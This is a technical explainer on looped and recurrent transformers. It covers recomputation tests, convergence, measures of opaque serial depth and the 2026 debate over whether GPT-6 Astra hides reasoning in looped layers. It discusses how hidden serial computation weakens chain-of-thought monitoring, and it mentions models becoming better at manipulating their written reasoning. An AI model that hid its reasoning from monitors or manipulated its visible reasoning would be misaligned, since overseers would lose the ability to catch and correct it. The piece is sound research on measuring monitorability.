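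But the full-bandwidth model can pass the test if the engineer also supplies the hidden states recorded during generation. One parallel pass then reproduces the keys and values with an error of about 1%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rounding. An engineer can remove any loop this way after recording everything it carries from one step to the next. The text is a complete record for an ordinary transformer, but a full-bandwidth transformer also needs the hidden states.

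Wang and colleagues found that they could nearly rebuild the cache even without the recorded states by running the same repeated passes as in training. They tested this on four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens. After three passes, the error was 1.17% for keys and 1.22% for values, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Increasing the number of passes to 32 improved the results little.

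Three passes through 24 layers are equivalent to a 72-layer feedforward stack whose weights repeat. Given the finished text, this stack came close to reproducing the hidden states of the original loop, which ran about 10,000 layer computations in sequence to write 420 tokens. The wiring allowed a long chain of hidden reasoning, but the model made little use of it on these problems.

The number of passes could measure how far hidden feedback reaches. An ordinary transformer needs one pass, while a full-bandwidth transformer needs at most as many passes as there are tokens, because each pass makes at least one more position exact. If a model needed hundreds of passes to reproduce its hidden states, it would be relying on a long chain of hidden steps, and a shallow stack couldn't replace it by this method.

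The result for three passes may not hold more widely. Wang and colleagues don't know why the states settle so quickly, but they suggest it is partly because training rewarded good predictions after every pass. In another experiment, the model had to keep track of eight values as the text repeatedly overwrote them. Feedback throughout the text worked better than feedback over only the last few tokens, so longer chains can matter. Training a model on text it generated with the feedback running might lead it to use longer chains more. Wang and colleagues also warn that hidden feedback makes it harder to monitor a model through its written reasoning.

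## Transformers that reuse their layers

In the full-bandwidth transformer, a hidden state returns to the bottom of the stack only when the model moves on to the next token. A looped transformer sends hidden states back through the same layers before predicting the next token. The loop is visible in the model's code, so researchers can use looped transformers to calibrate a test for recurrence. If a test fails to detect the loop in these models, or detects one in an ordinary transformer of the same depth, it won't be reliable on a model whose design is secret.

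### Opening layers, a repeated block and closing layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its forward pass has three parts:

- **Opening layers:** e = P(x)
- **Repeated block:** s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r
- **Closing layers:** prediction = C(s(r))

The opening layers turn the text x into hidden states e. The block starts from random numbers, s(0), and updates them r times. The closing layers turn the result into a prediction. With p opening layers, k layers in the block and c closing layers, the model performs p + k × r + c layer computations. If the toy transformer's four layers were split into one opening layer, a two-layer block and one closing layer, three passes through the block would give 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8 layer computations from four sets of weights.

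The block receives e again on every pass, so the text keeps influencing the result. Suppose the state is a single number and the block computes s(i) = 0.5 × s(i−1) + e. With e = 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. A state that starts at 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and also approaches 2. Without e, the state would approach 0 whatever the text was.

| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Typical passes in training | Layer computations |
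|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0, 48, 0 | 4 | 192 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 200 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 60 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0, 22, 0 | 2 | 44 |

Geiping and colleagues varied r at random during training so that Huginn would work with different numbers of passes. ByteDance's Ouro has no opening or closing layers and doesn't feed the input back in. According to Stafiniak, in *Solving the Loop*, its developers trained it on trillions of tokens and report that it matches ordinary models several times its size. Engineers made Retrofitted Llama by training an ordinary transformer further with its middle layers repeated. The machine-learning writer Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried both approaches and got better results by training with the loop from the start.

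### A fixed point for each layer

A fixed point is a state that the block returns unchanged, such as 2 for the one-number block. When the block has several layers, each layer's output can settle on a different state. Suppose the first layer computes u = 0.5 × v + 3 and the second computes v = u − 2. Starting from v = 0, the layers alternately output 3, 1, 3.5, 1.5, 3.75 and 1.75. The first layer's output approaches 4 and the second's approaches 2, so the full sequence ends up cycling between them.

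In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in Huginn, Ouro, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics questions with their solutions, and measured how far each layer's hidden state was from its state on the last pass. The distance fell quickly in every model except Ouro, whose states kept drifting.

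The distance has to be zero at pass 128, so the evidence for convergence is how early it falls. The size of the change from one pass to the next is a worse guide, because the changes can shrink without the states converging. In Ouro the changes also became small, but the states never settled. Similarly, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

Attention also settled, with each layer's attention pattern (how much weight each token gives to the others) most similar to the same layer's pattern on other passes. Blayney and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights and bounded inputs, small changes in the hidden states can cause only small changes in attention, so this similarity isn't independent evidence of convergence.

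The states of a few tokens do not settle to a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues found that the state for "3", in a question about a three-egg omelette, went round an orbit, and that some other states drifted steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues then checked the whole set of test questions. In Huginn, only 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, or 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that had produced the original examples. The exact rates depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

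Convergence seems to depend more on the design than on what the model has learned. Untrained 12-layer blocks usually converged if they received the input on every pass, and never did without it. Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number set how much of the state carried over to the next pass. When that number was 0.25, the model was stable for 128 passes, although it had used at most 16 in training. When it was 1, the model's states kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond the trained range. A model can therefore loop without converging, as Ouro does.

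### Stages that repeat on every pass

In an ordinary transformer, early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers to build representations that are useful for other tasks, and late layers to refine the prediction. Blayney and colleagues tested whether a looped model spreads these stages over its whole depth or repeats them on every pass. They scored each layer by how evenly it spread its attention, from 0 if each token attended to only one token to 1 if it attended equally to all the available tokens. They correlated the layer scores from one pass with those from an ordinary model.

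| Looped model | Ordinary model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The first correlation is unsurprising, since retrofitted Llama was made from the model it is compared with. Parcae is better evidence that stages can develop within a loop, because its developers trained it from scratch. But Parcae's score also includes the opening and closing layers, which run only once, so some of the similarity may come from outside the loop.

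Huginn is the clear exception. It rescales its hidden states after every layer, which prevents the very large values that seem to cause these stages in other models. When Blayney and colleagues disabled the component that produces such values in retrofitted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. This supports their explanation, though they didn't test it by changing Huginn.

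Counting the repeated stages can give the wrong number of passes through the loop. Ouro 2.6B's developers made its 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller Ouro and continuing training. Each half of the block now resembles a whole Llama model, so the stages appear eight times in a forward pass that goes through the loop four times.

### Looking for reasoning steps in Huginn

Repeated passes might allow a model to reason step by step without writing the steps out. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn with short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, 6 should become a leading candidate before 7. They decoded the hidden states on each of 16 passes into scores for every token, either directly or after running them through the closing layers.

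Lu and colleagues used 67 sums that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in the rankings during the first passes, with the final result ahead. If Huginn were reasoning step by step, the intermediate result should have come first. In most examples the two changed places at around the sixth pass, which Lu and colleagues suggest could be a re-evaluation of the answer. They acknowledge that their methods could have missed a subtler process. Huginn was also a poor subject for this test, because it got only 19% of such sums right.

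The readings depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Decoding the fourth layer of the block directly gave words such as "friendships", but passing its output through the closing layers first gave digits. Decoding the first layer directly also gave digits. The ranking of the model's eventual answer therefore rose and fell periodically across the forward pass. In ordinary transformers, the same kind of decoding usually shows an early guess that improves smoothly.

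### Which tokens gain from each pass

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, measured how much each pass improves predictions. Their model has a gate g that controls how much of the old state survives:

new state = g × old state + (1 − g) × proposed state.

If g is 0.9, the old value is 2, and the block's candidate value is 10, then the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. The most closely analysed version has one opening layer, a block of five layers that runs six times, and five closing layers, so it performs 36 layer computations with 11 sets of weights.

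The paper measured the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The average loss was 5.29 before the first pass, 3.77 after one, 3.14 after two and 2.68 after six. The first two passes produced 82% of the total improvement. The paper reports 77%, but that doesn't match its own losses.

Hegazy and colleagues then divided the tokens into ten groups by their loss before the first pass. Over six passes, the loss fell by 0.49 for the easiest group and 5.02 for the hardest. This means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 1.6 in the easiest group and 150 in the hardest. Hegazy and colleagues interpret this as the model directing more computation to difficult tokens.

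That interpretation is doubtful, because every token went through all six passes. The gate let through only slightly more change for difficult tokens, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.07. Easy tokens also had little room to improve, since the loss can't fall below zero. An ordinary transformer measured at successive layers could well show the same pattern.

The ranking also depends on whether the gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. Loss fell by 3.39 on rare tokens and by 1.92 on punctuation and other very short tokens. But the drop was only 42% of the initial loss for rare tokens, compared with 67% for the short ones.

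### Gradual refinement without a loop

Ordinary transformers are residual networks, which means that each layer adds a correction to the hidden state it receives:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ−1)).

Separate layers, where each layer ℓ has its own function f_ℓ, can also refine an estimate gradually. Starting from a state of 0, three layers that add 1, 0.5 and 0.25 produce 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the same values as the one-number loop.

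A looped model that runs its layers a fixed number of times, r, can be unrolled into a feedforward model with r copies of those layers. The two models have the same activations, so we can't use convergence, cycles, attention patterns that settle, or gains from each pass to distinguish them.

Activations may still help distinguish a looped model from an independently trained stack of layers. Hegazy and colleagues compared their looped model with an ordinary 36-layer transformer, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The looped model's states after passes two to six all scored at least 0.907 against one another. Each most resembled layer 11 of the ordinary model, and none strongly resembled any layer after layer 20. The loop apparently refined one kind of representation, while the ordinary model's later layers produced different kinds. But this comparison covers only one pair of models.

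The looped model averaged 42.08% on nine benchmarks and the ordinary one 42.05%, with almost the same amount of computation, so accuracy did not distinguish them.

Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a version trained with only one pass. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn scored 9.0% on the GSM8K mathematics test and the one-pass version scored 1.8%. However, Huginn performed 132 layer computations and the other model only eight, so the result shows that the extra computation helped, but not that a loop was better than separate layers.

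### Repeated weights and memory use

The most direct check compares the layers' weights. A looped program stores one set of weights for each layer in the block and reuses it, whereas an unrolled twin stores identical copies. Ordinary training would almost never produce identical layers by chance, so finding them shows that the model repeats a computation. Reading the program then shows whether the repetition uses a loop or a stack. Comparing weights can miss a loop if the designers add a small adjustment to the weights on each pass, as in one of the models that Hegazy and colleagues used for comparison.

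Memory use is a less direct clue. A reused layer receives different hidden states on each pass, so it adds new keys and values to the KV cache each time. Raschka explains that Nanbeige, which stores weights for 22 layers, therefore needs as much cache as a 44-layer transformer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this growth makes many passes impractical on devices with little memory.

Measurements by Hegazy and colleagues show the same mismatch. Their medium looped model performs 24 layer computations with 127 million parameters, while the ordinary 24-layer model has 354 million. Based on the memory they report for one text and for 32, each model needs about 0.09 GiB of cache per text. An ordinary residual network needs only one set of keys and values per layer, so a cache larger than that suggests that layers run more than once.

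A looped model can still have a small cache. Hegazy and colleagues averaged the keys and values across passes, which cut the memory needed for 32 texts from 3.32 to 1.44 GiB. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, rose slightly, from 33.65% to 33.90%.

### Changing the number of passes

Engineers can change r in a looped model without adding weights. Geiping and colleagues did this with Huginn on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Lu and colleagues did it on GSM8K and told the model to give only the final answer.

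| Passes | ARC-Easy | GSM8K, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | not tested |
| 4 | 57.2% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 4.9% |
| 256 | not tested | 4.6% |

The gains from extra passes soon levelled off, and the passes did not replace written reasoning. When Huginn could write out its steps, it scored 24.9% on GSM8K even under strict marking.

The fall in performance at low r is weak evidence of a loop. Going from 32 passes to one removes 124 of Huginn's 132 layer computations, and an ordinary transformer would also do badly if it lost so many layers. Engineers can train ordinary models to give usable answers from early layers, so a gentle decline wouldn't distinguish a looped model from an ordinary one either.

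Increasing the number of passes is more informative, but an ordinary model can sometimes benefit from extra passes too. Mozer and colleagues cite several methods that improve a model's reasoning by repeating layers only at inference. Geiping and colleagues cite evidence that the middle layers of ordinary transformers are largely interchangeable, which may be why these models still work when layers are repeated.

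The test can also miss a real loop. In an earlier attempt to train Huginn, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text equally well with one pass or 32, although its program still contained the loop. Changing r therefore tests whether a model uses its loop, which can't be determined from the program alone.

### Convergence beyond the trained number of passes

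Running networks for more passes than they were trained on can reveal differences between ones that behaved identically up to that point. After 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the one-number loop produces 1.875 and keeps approaching 2. Repeating the last layer of the stack that added 1, 0.5 and 0.25 adds 0.25 every time, so the output goes to 2, 2.25 and 2.5 and keeps growing.

But another ordinary layer could have produced the same step from 1.5 to 1.75 by moving the state halfway to 2. Repeating that layer would also give 1.875, so convergence beyond the trained depth doesn't prove that a model was built to loop. An unrolled twin would also keep converging if the engineer added more copies of its block.

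A failure to converge doesn't rule out a loop either. Ouro gets worse beyond its trained number of passes, and the gated model's loss rises slightly, from 2.68 after six passes to 2.74 after twelve. By contrast, Huginn and retrofitted Llama remain stable well beyond the number of passes typically used in their training.

The one-pass version of Parcae would make a good control because it has the same architecture and number of parameters as the looped version but was trained without looping. Running its middle layers for 128 passes would show how much of the looped version's convergence comes from training with a loop and how much from the architecture.

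Deep equilibrium models, which Stafiniak describes, use a numerical solver to find the fixed point directly instead of running a set sequence of passes. For the one-number block, this means solving s = 0.5 × s + 1 to get s = 2. The final state doesn't show how many steps the solver took, so convergence is also a poor measure of how long a model has been computing.

All these checks require access to the weights or control of the software. An outsider could measure how fast a model generates text, but this would be weak evidence, because the large gated model was only 10% slower than the ordinary 36-layer model. Raschka notes that open weights would let people check unconfirmed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped.

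### A longer computation without a running state

Looping layers within a forward pass gives a model more steps for each token by making the stack effectively taller. The model still can't carry a state forward indefinitely because, as Mozer and colleagues explain, the state moves up through the stack from token to token.

The toy model with eight layer computations could apply at most eight shuffles if it applied them one at a time. To apply 300 this way, it would need r = 149, since 1 + 2 × 149 + 1 = 300. Combining shuffles in pairs would take fewer passes, but the number of passes would still have to grow with the length of the text.

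However, Huginn can pass state between tokens if engineers change how they run it. Geiping and colleagues started the block from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, which reduced the average number of passes needed by one or two. This change gives the model step recurrence in addition to its loop within each forward pass.

One of Geiping and colleagues' memory-saving methods has a similar effect. Normally, each pass reads only the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on the same pass. This method gives Huginn a fixed number of cache slots and overwrites them in rotation. With four slots and 32 passes, pass 29 is the last to write to the slot that pass 1 used. When the model generates the next token, its first pass therefore reads the keys and values that pass 29 produced at earlier tokens. A result from late in one token's computation can then reach the start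 of a later token's computation without appearing in the text.

The change did not appear to harm conversation quality, as Huginn scored 5.86 out of 10 on the benchmark MT-Bench with four slots and 5.63 in its standard form. But it should change the result of the recomputation test. Huginn should pass with separate caches and the same random starting numbers, like other looped transformers. It should generally fail with shared slots, because the early passes at each generated token used results from late passes at previous tokens. The same weights can therefore have step recurrence or lack it, depending on how the software manages the cache.

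## GPT-6 Astra and the measurement of hidden serial depth

The surest way to find out whether a model reuses its layers is to inspect its weights or its software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but has published neither, so the public argument over whether Astra reuses its layers has relied on a leak, a few statements by OpenAI staff and tests of the model's behaviour.

### The leak and OpenAI's response

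The technology publication The Information reported on Tuesday 1 September that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looped layers, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). Hashim writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that the claim came from one anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes parts of the report, including its caution that the loss of readable reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue" for Astra itself.

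Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Kahn reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026) that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company was breaking one of the industry's few red lines. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers from OpenAI and several rivals had argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's written reasoning gives developers a rare chance to catch an intention to misbehave.

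About four hours after the story broke, Pachocki replied on the social network X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news and described the change as a minor increase in depth.

The release two days later added nothing about the design. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the architecture, and the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributes this to a jump in intelligence rather than changes in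 architecture.

OpenAI has therefore confirmed that it limited Astra's depth, but not that Astra is looped. Pachocki didn't deny that it is, and when Hashim asked for details, the company referred back to Pachocki's post. The closest thing to confirmation is Kahn's secondhand report that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra is looped, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

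Some of the confusion comes from the word "recurrent". Korbak wrote that the day a leading lab trains a large recurrent language model would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that "this day is not today". The Information, however, reported recurrent depth. Both can be right if Korbak meant a model that passes hidden states from token to token, because a model can loop within a forward pass without doing that.

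### Two ways to double the depth

Another Astral Codex Ten essay sets out the argument that looping is harmless in itself. A four-layer transformer that runs its middle two layers three times can do no more hidden reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer transformer. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of processing, the danger would come from letting a model run that many layers without writing anything down, whether or not the layers were distinct. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody objected to the increase.

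Critics reply that loops make further increases much easier. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Others told Kahn that rival companies might copy the technique and take it further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't much troubled by a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was concerned about a gradual slide towards many loops.

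How easy an increase would be depends on which resources are limited. A looped model needs as much arithmetic as an equally deep stack, as Raschka explains, and saves only the memory that holds the weights, although Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. Each extra pass also adds time to every token, which leaves less of the computing budget for written reasoning. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved their model, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

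Developers have an incentive to loop a little. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. By the study's estimates, they needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text as well as the ordinary models.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the comparison with extra layers is a good answer to the claim that Astra itself does long hidden reasoning. It does not address the worry about later models, which depends on whether somebody finds a way to make the tenth or hundredth pass useful enough to justify the extra compute. The available evidence suggests that nobody has yet, but that reflects current training methods and could change quickly.

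### Counting the steps between readable points

Pachocki didn't define "depth", and OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah had already proposed a definition in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026). They measure depth as the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without passing through anything a person can read.

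To measure opaque serial depth, researchers describe the model as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations in which values flow only forwards. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms a single number. The researchers then mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

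Nobody can search every possible circuit, so researchers count the steps in one circuit that works, which gives an upper bound on serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the count on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative results with zero.

- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one replacement, 2 steps.
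- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four numbers in pairs, and one replacement, 4 steps.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, 3 steps.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so widening a layer adds steps only through extra rounds of addition, one for each doubling of the width.

The same method gives the following bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

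| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on the bound, since doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

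Design changes can matter far more. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of a hidden state, and K is the number of hidden reasoning steps. The expressions show how each bound grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Layers that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Hidden states fed back in place of written reasoning | K × L × (log T + log D) |
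| Unreadable memory kept from one query to the next | No limit from L, T or D |

The measure can't detect a loop, and its designers didn't intend it to. A circuit has no cycles, so anyone who calculates a model's depth has to unroll its loops first. Sixty layers run twice therefore get the same bound as 120 separate layers of the same kind. The definition also needs a limit on the circuit's size. Without one, a giant lookup table could replace any network and make long reasoning look shallow, a problem familiar from the unfolding argument.

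An upper bound on depth also doesn't measure how much hidden reasoning a model does, because the model may never use most of the steps available to it. An early version of Huginn, for example, learned to ignore its loop.

### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable states

What counts as readable can change the result more than any detail of the circuit. The clearest example is DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of many tokens at once and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

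In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth both ways and compared it with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which DiffusionGemma was adapted.

| Model and assumption | Bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

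The highest figure applies only if the model makes 48 revisions, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

To find out which assumption was better, Engels and colleagues restricted what the model could pass on. Its scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science didn't change when they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or of only those above 3%. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% rule, most were the word that ended up in that position, a similar word or a word from nearby in the final text. The eight most likely tokens included many that made no sense, because once the model is almost certain of one token, the other seven are nearly arbitrary.

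This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need an unreadable channel for the tasks tested. But reading each draft doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next, and every position can influence every other at each revision. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on this model's design and training, so a later model of the same kind might use the channel differently.

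The depth figures are rough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The calculator gave 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the other model, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But for Gemma 4, Engels and colleagues obtained a higher bound for the mixture-of-experts model (21,235) than for the larger 31B model (13,750), which uses all its weights. The calculator had overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with calculations by hand, and it may handle some designs worse than others, so ratios between closely related models are more reliable than comparisons across designs.

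### A rule that developers can apply before training

Testing whether a model's intermediate states are readable requires a finished model. By then a developer has already spent the money. Redwood Research's version, which first appeared on its blog in September 2026, avoids this by basing readability on how the model is built. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable if it meets three main conditions:

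- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as hidden states or invented tokens.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else.

They also rule out training that sends error corrections back through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed. Their name for the result is NLS depth, and for a standard transformer it is roughly

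L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

Suppose a model with 100 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, so the depth is 8,200. Running all the layers twice would double the depth to 16,400, the same as for a 200-layer model. If the model instead returned its top hidden state to the bottom layer at every token, as the full-bandwidth transformer does, the depth over 1,000 tokens would be about 8.2 million, even if it also wrote a token each time.

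Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a serial depth above 17,000, so the 100-layer model run twice would still be within the existing range. But they found that depth has grown slowly, and they estimate that doubling it is equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. The full-bandwidth model would be about 500 times as deep as any of those open models.

They also note that comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the change from its immediate predecessors. If those models were two-thirds as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, depth tripled. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible, and that greater depth may have contributed significantly to the fall in monitorability. Korbak disagrees. Training a shallower Astra on the same data and monitoring both models would be the obvious way to resolve this, but only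 OpenAI could do it.

Because the rule works in advance, a model's written reasoning would still count as readable even if reinforcement learning later turned it into gibberish. The measure can also overstate serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, as a flaw in their definition, because that depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

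### Response time per token

A user who can only send queries to a model still has some evidence about its depth, the simplest being speed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that circuit depth sets the minimum time a computation takes, however many processors share the work. A model that runs more layers in sequence should therefore take longer to produce each token, all else being equal.

Suppose a chip needs 0.1 milliseconds for each layer. A model with 120 separate layers and a model that runs 60 layers twice would both take 12 milliseconds per token, so we can't distinguish them by timing. Timing also can't give a precise measure of total depth, because the delay depends on the chips, the width of the layers and how many people are using the service.

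Generation speed can set an upper limit on serial depth. If tokens arrive every 10 milliseconds and no available chip could finish a layer in less than 0.02 milliseconds, the model can't run more than 500 layers for each token. The limit is higher if a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which is a common shortcut. If the large model accepts four drafted tokens each time, the limit rises to 2,000 layers.

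Even a loose upper bound on serial depth could rule out the most worrying designs. One researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, who writes as xuan, thought the early reaction was overdone but would reconsider if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. At 12 milliseconds per pass, each token would take 1.2 seconds. Users would notice this delay if they timed only the visible answer, excluding the earlier pause for hidden written reasoning.

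Uneven timing doesn't establish that a model chooses how many passes to make, because an ordinary deep model that stops early on easy tokens would produce the same pattern. The length of the written reasoning is no better as a clue. Raschka observes that Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy, but Sol also needs far fewer than Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A more capable model may need fewer tokens simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

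### Accuracy without written reasoning

An outsider can also give a model problems with more and more dependent steps, forbid it to write anything before the answer, and look for the point at which it fails. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* set the reasoning effort to low and used a prompt that asked for immediate answers. A follow-up experiment with these settings recorded no hidden reasoning tokens in 71,000 responses.

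Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of 37 benchmarks previously run on other models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to 10 lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
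| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

The lookup test comes closest to measuring serial depth, because each lookup depends on the one before. But it stops at ten lookups, and an ordinary transformer with dozens of layers has enough of them to do ten steps one at a time, so a perfect score is no evidence of a loop. Longer chains would show where Astra fails, but adding layers to an ordinary model would also let it handle longer chains, so the result could at best indicate total depth.

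The team also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. Their best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra did so well on many of the tests that the estimate from the raw data was 2.5 hours. It fell to 19 minutes only after the team added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of that length. Human time is also a poor stand-in for serial steps, since a person may spend an hour on work that a model can do in parallel.

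Another of their results suggests that depth isn't the only limit. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, filler in the prompt allows more parallel computation without increasing serial depth. If Astra works the same way between tokens, its ability to answer immediately comes partly from parallel computation.

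Better training could produce similar gains. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after the release, lists three reasons why written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a guide: models mix it with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating it, and improved pre-training has made them smarter without it. The essay doesn't list looping, but extra depth could also make a model smarter without written reasoning, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell the two causes apart. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, also said that its estimate for mathematics may be too high because Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

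### Disclosing the design

Access to Astra's code would make most of this guesswork unnecessary. The calculator built by Brown-Cohen and colleagues runs in a few seconds and needs only the architecture, so an auditor could check Pachocki's figure without seeing the trained weights. Reading the code would also show whether Astra repeats its layers. It is the only method open to outsiders that would clearly distinguish a looped model from an equally deep ordinary one.

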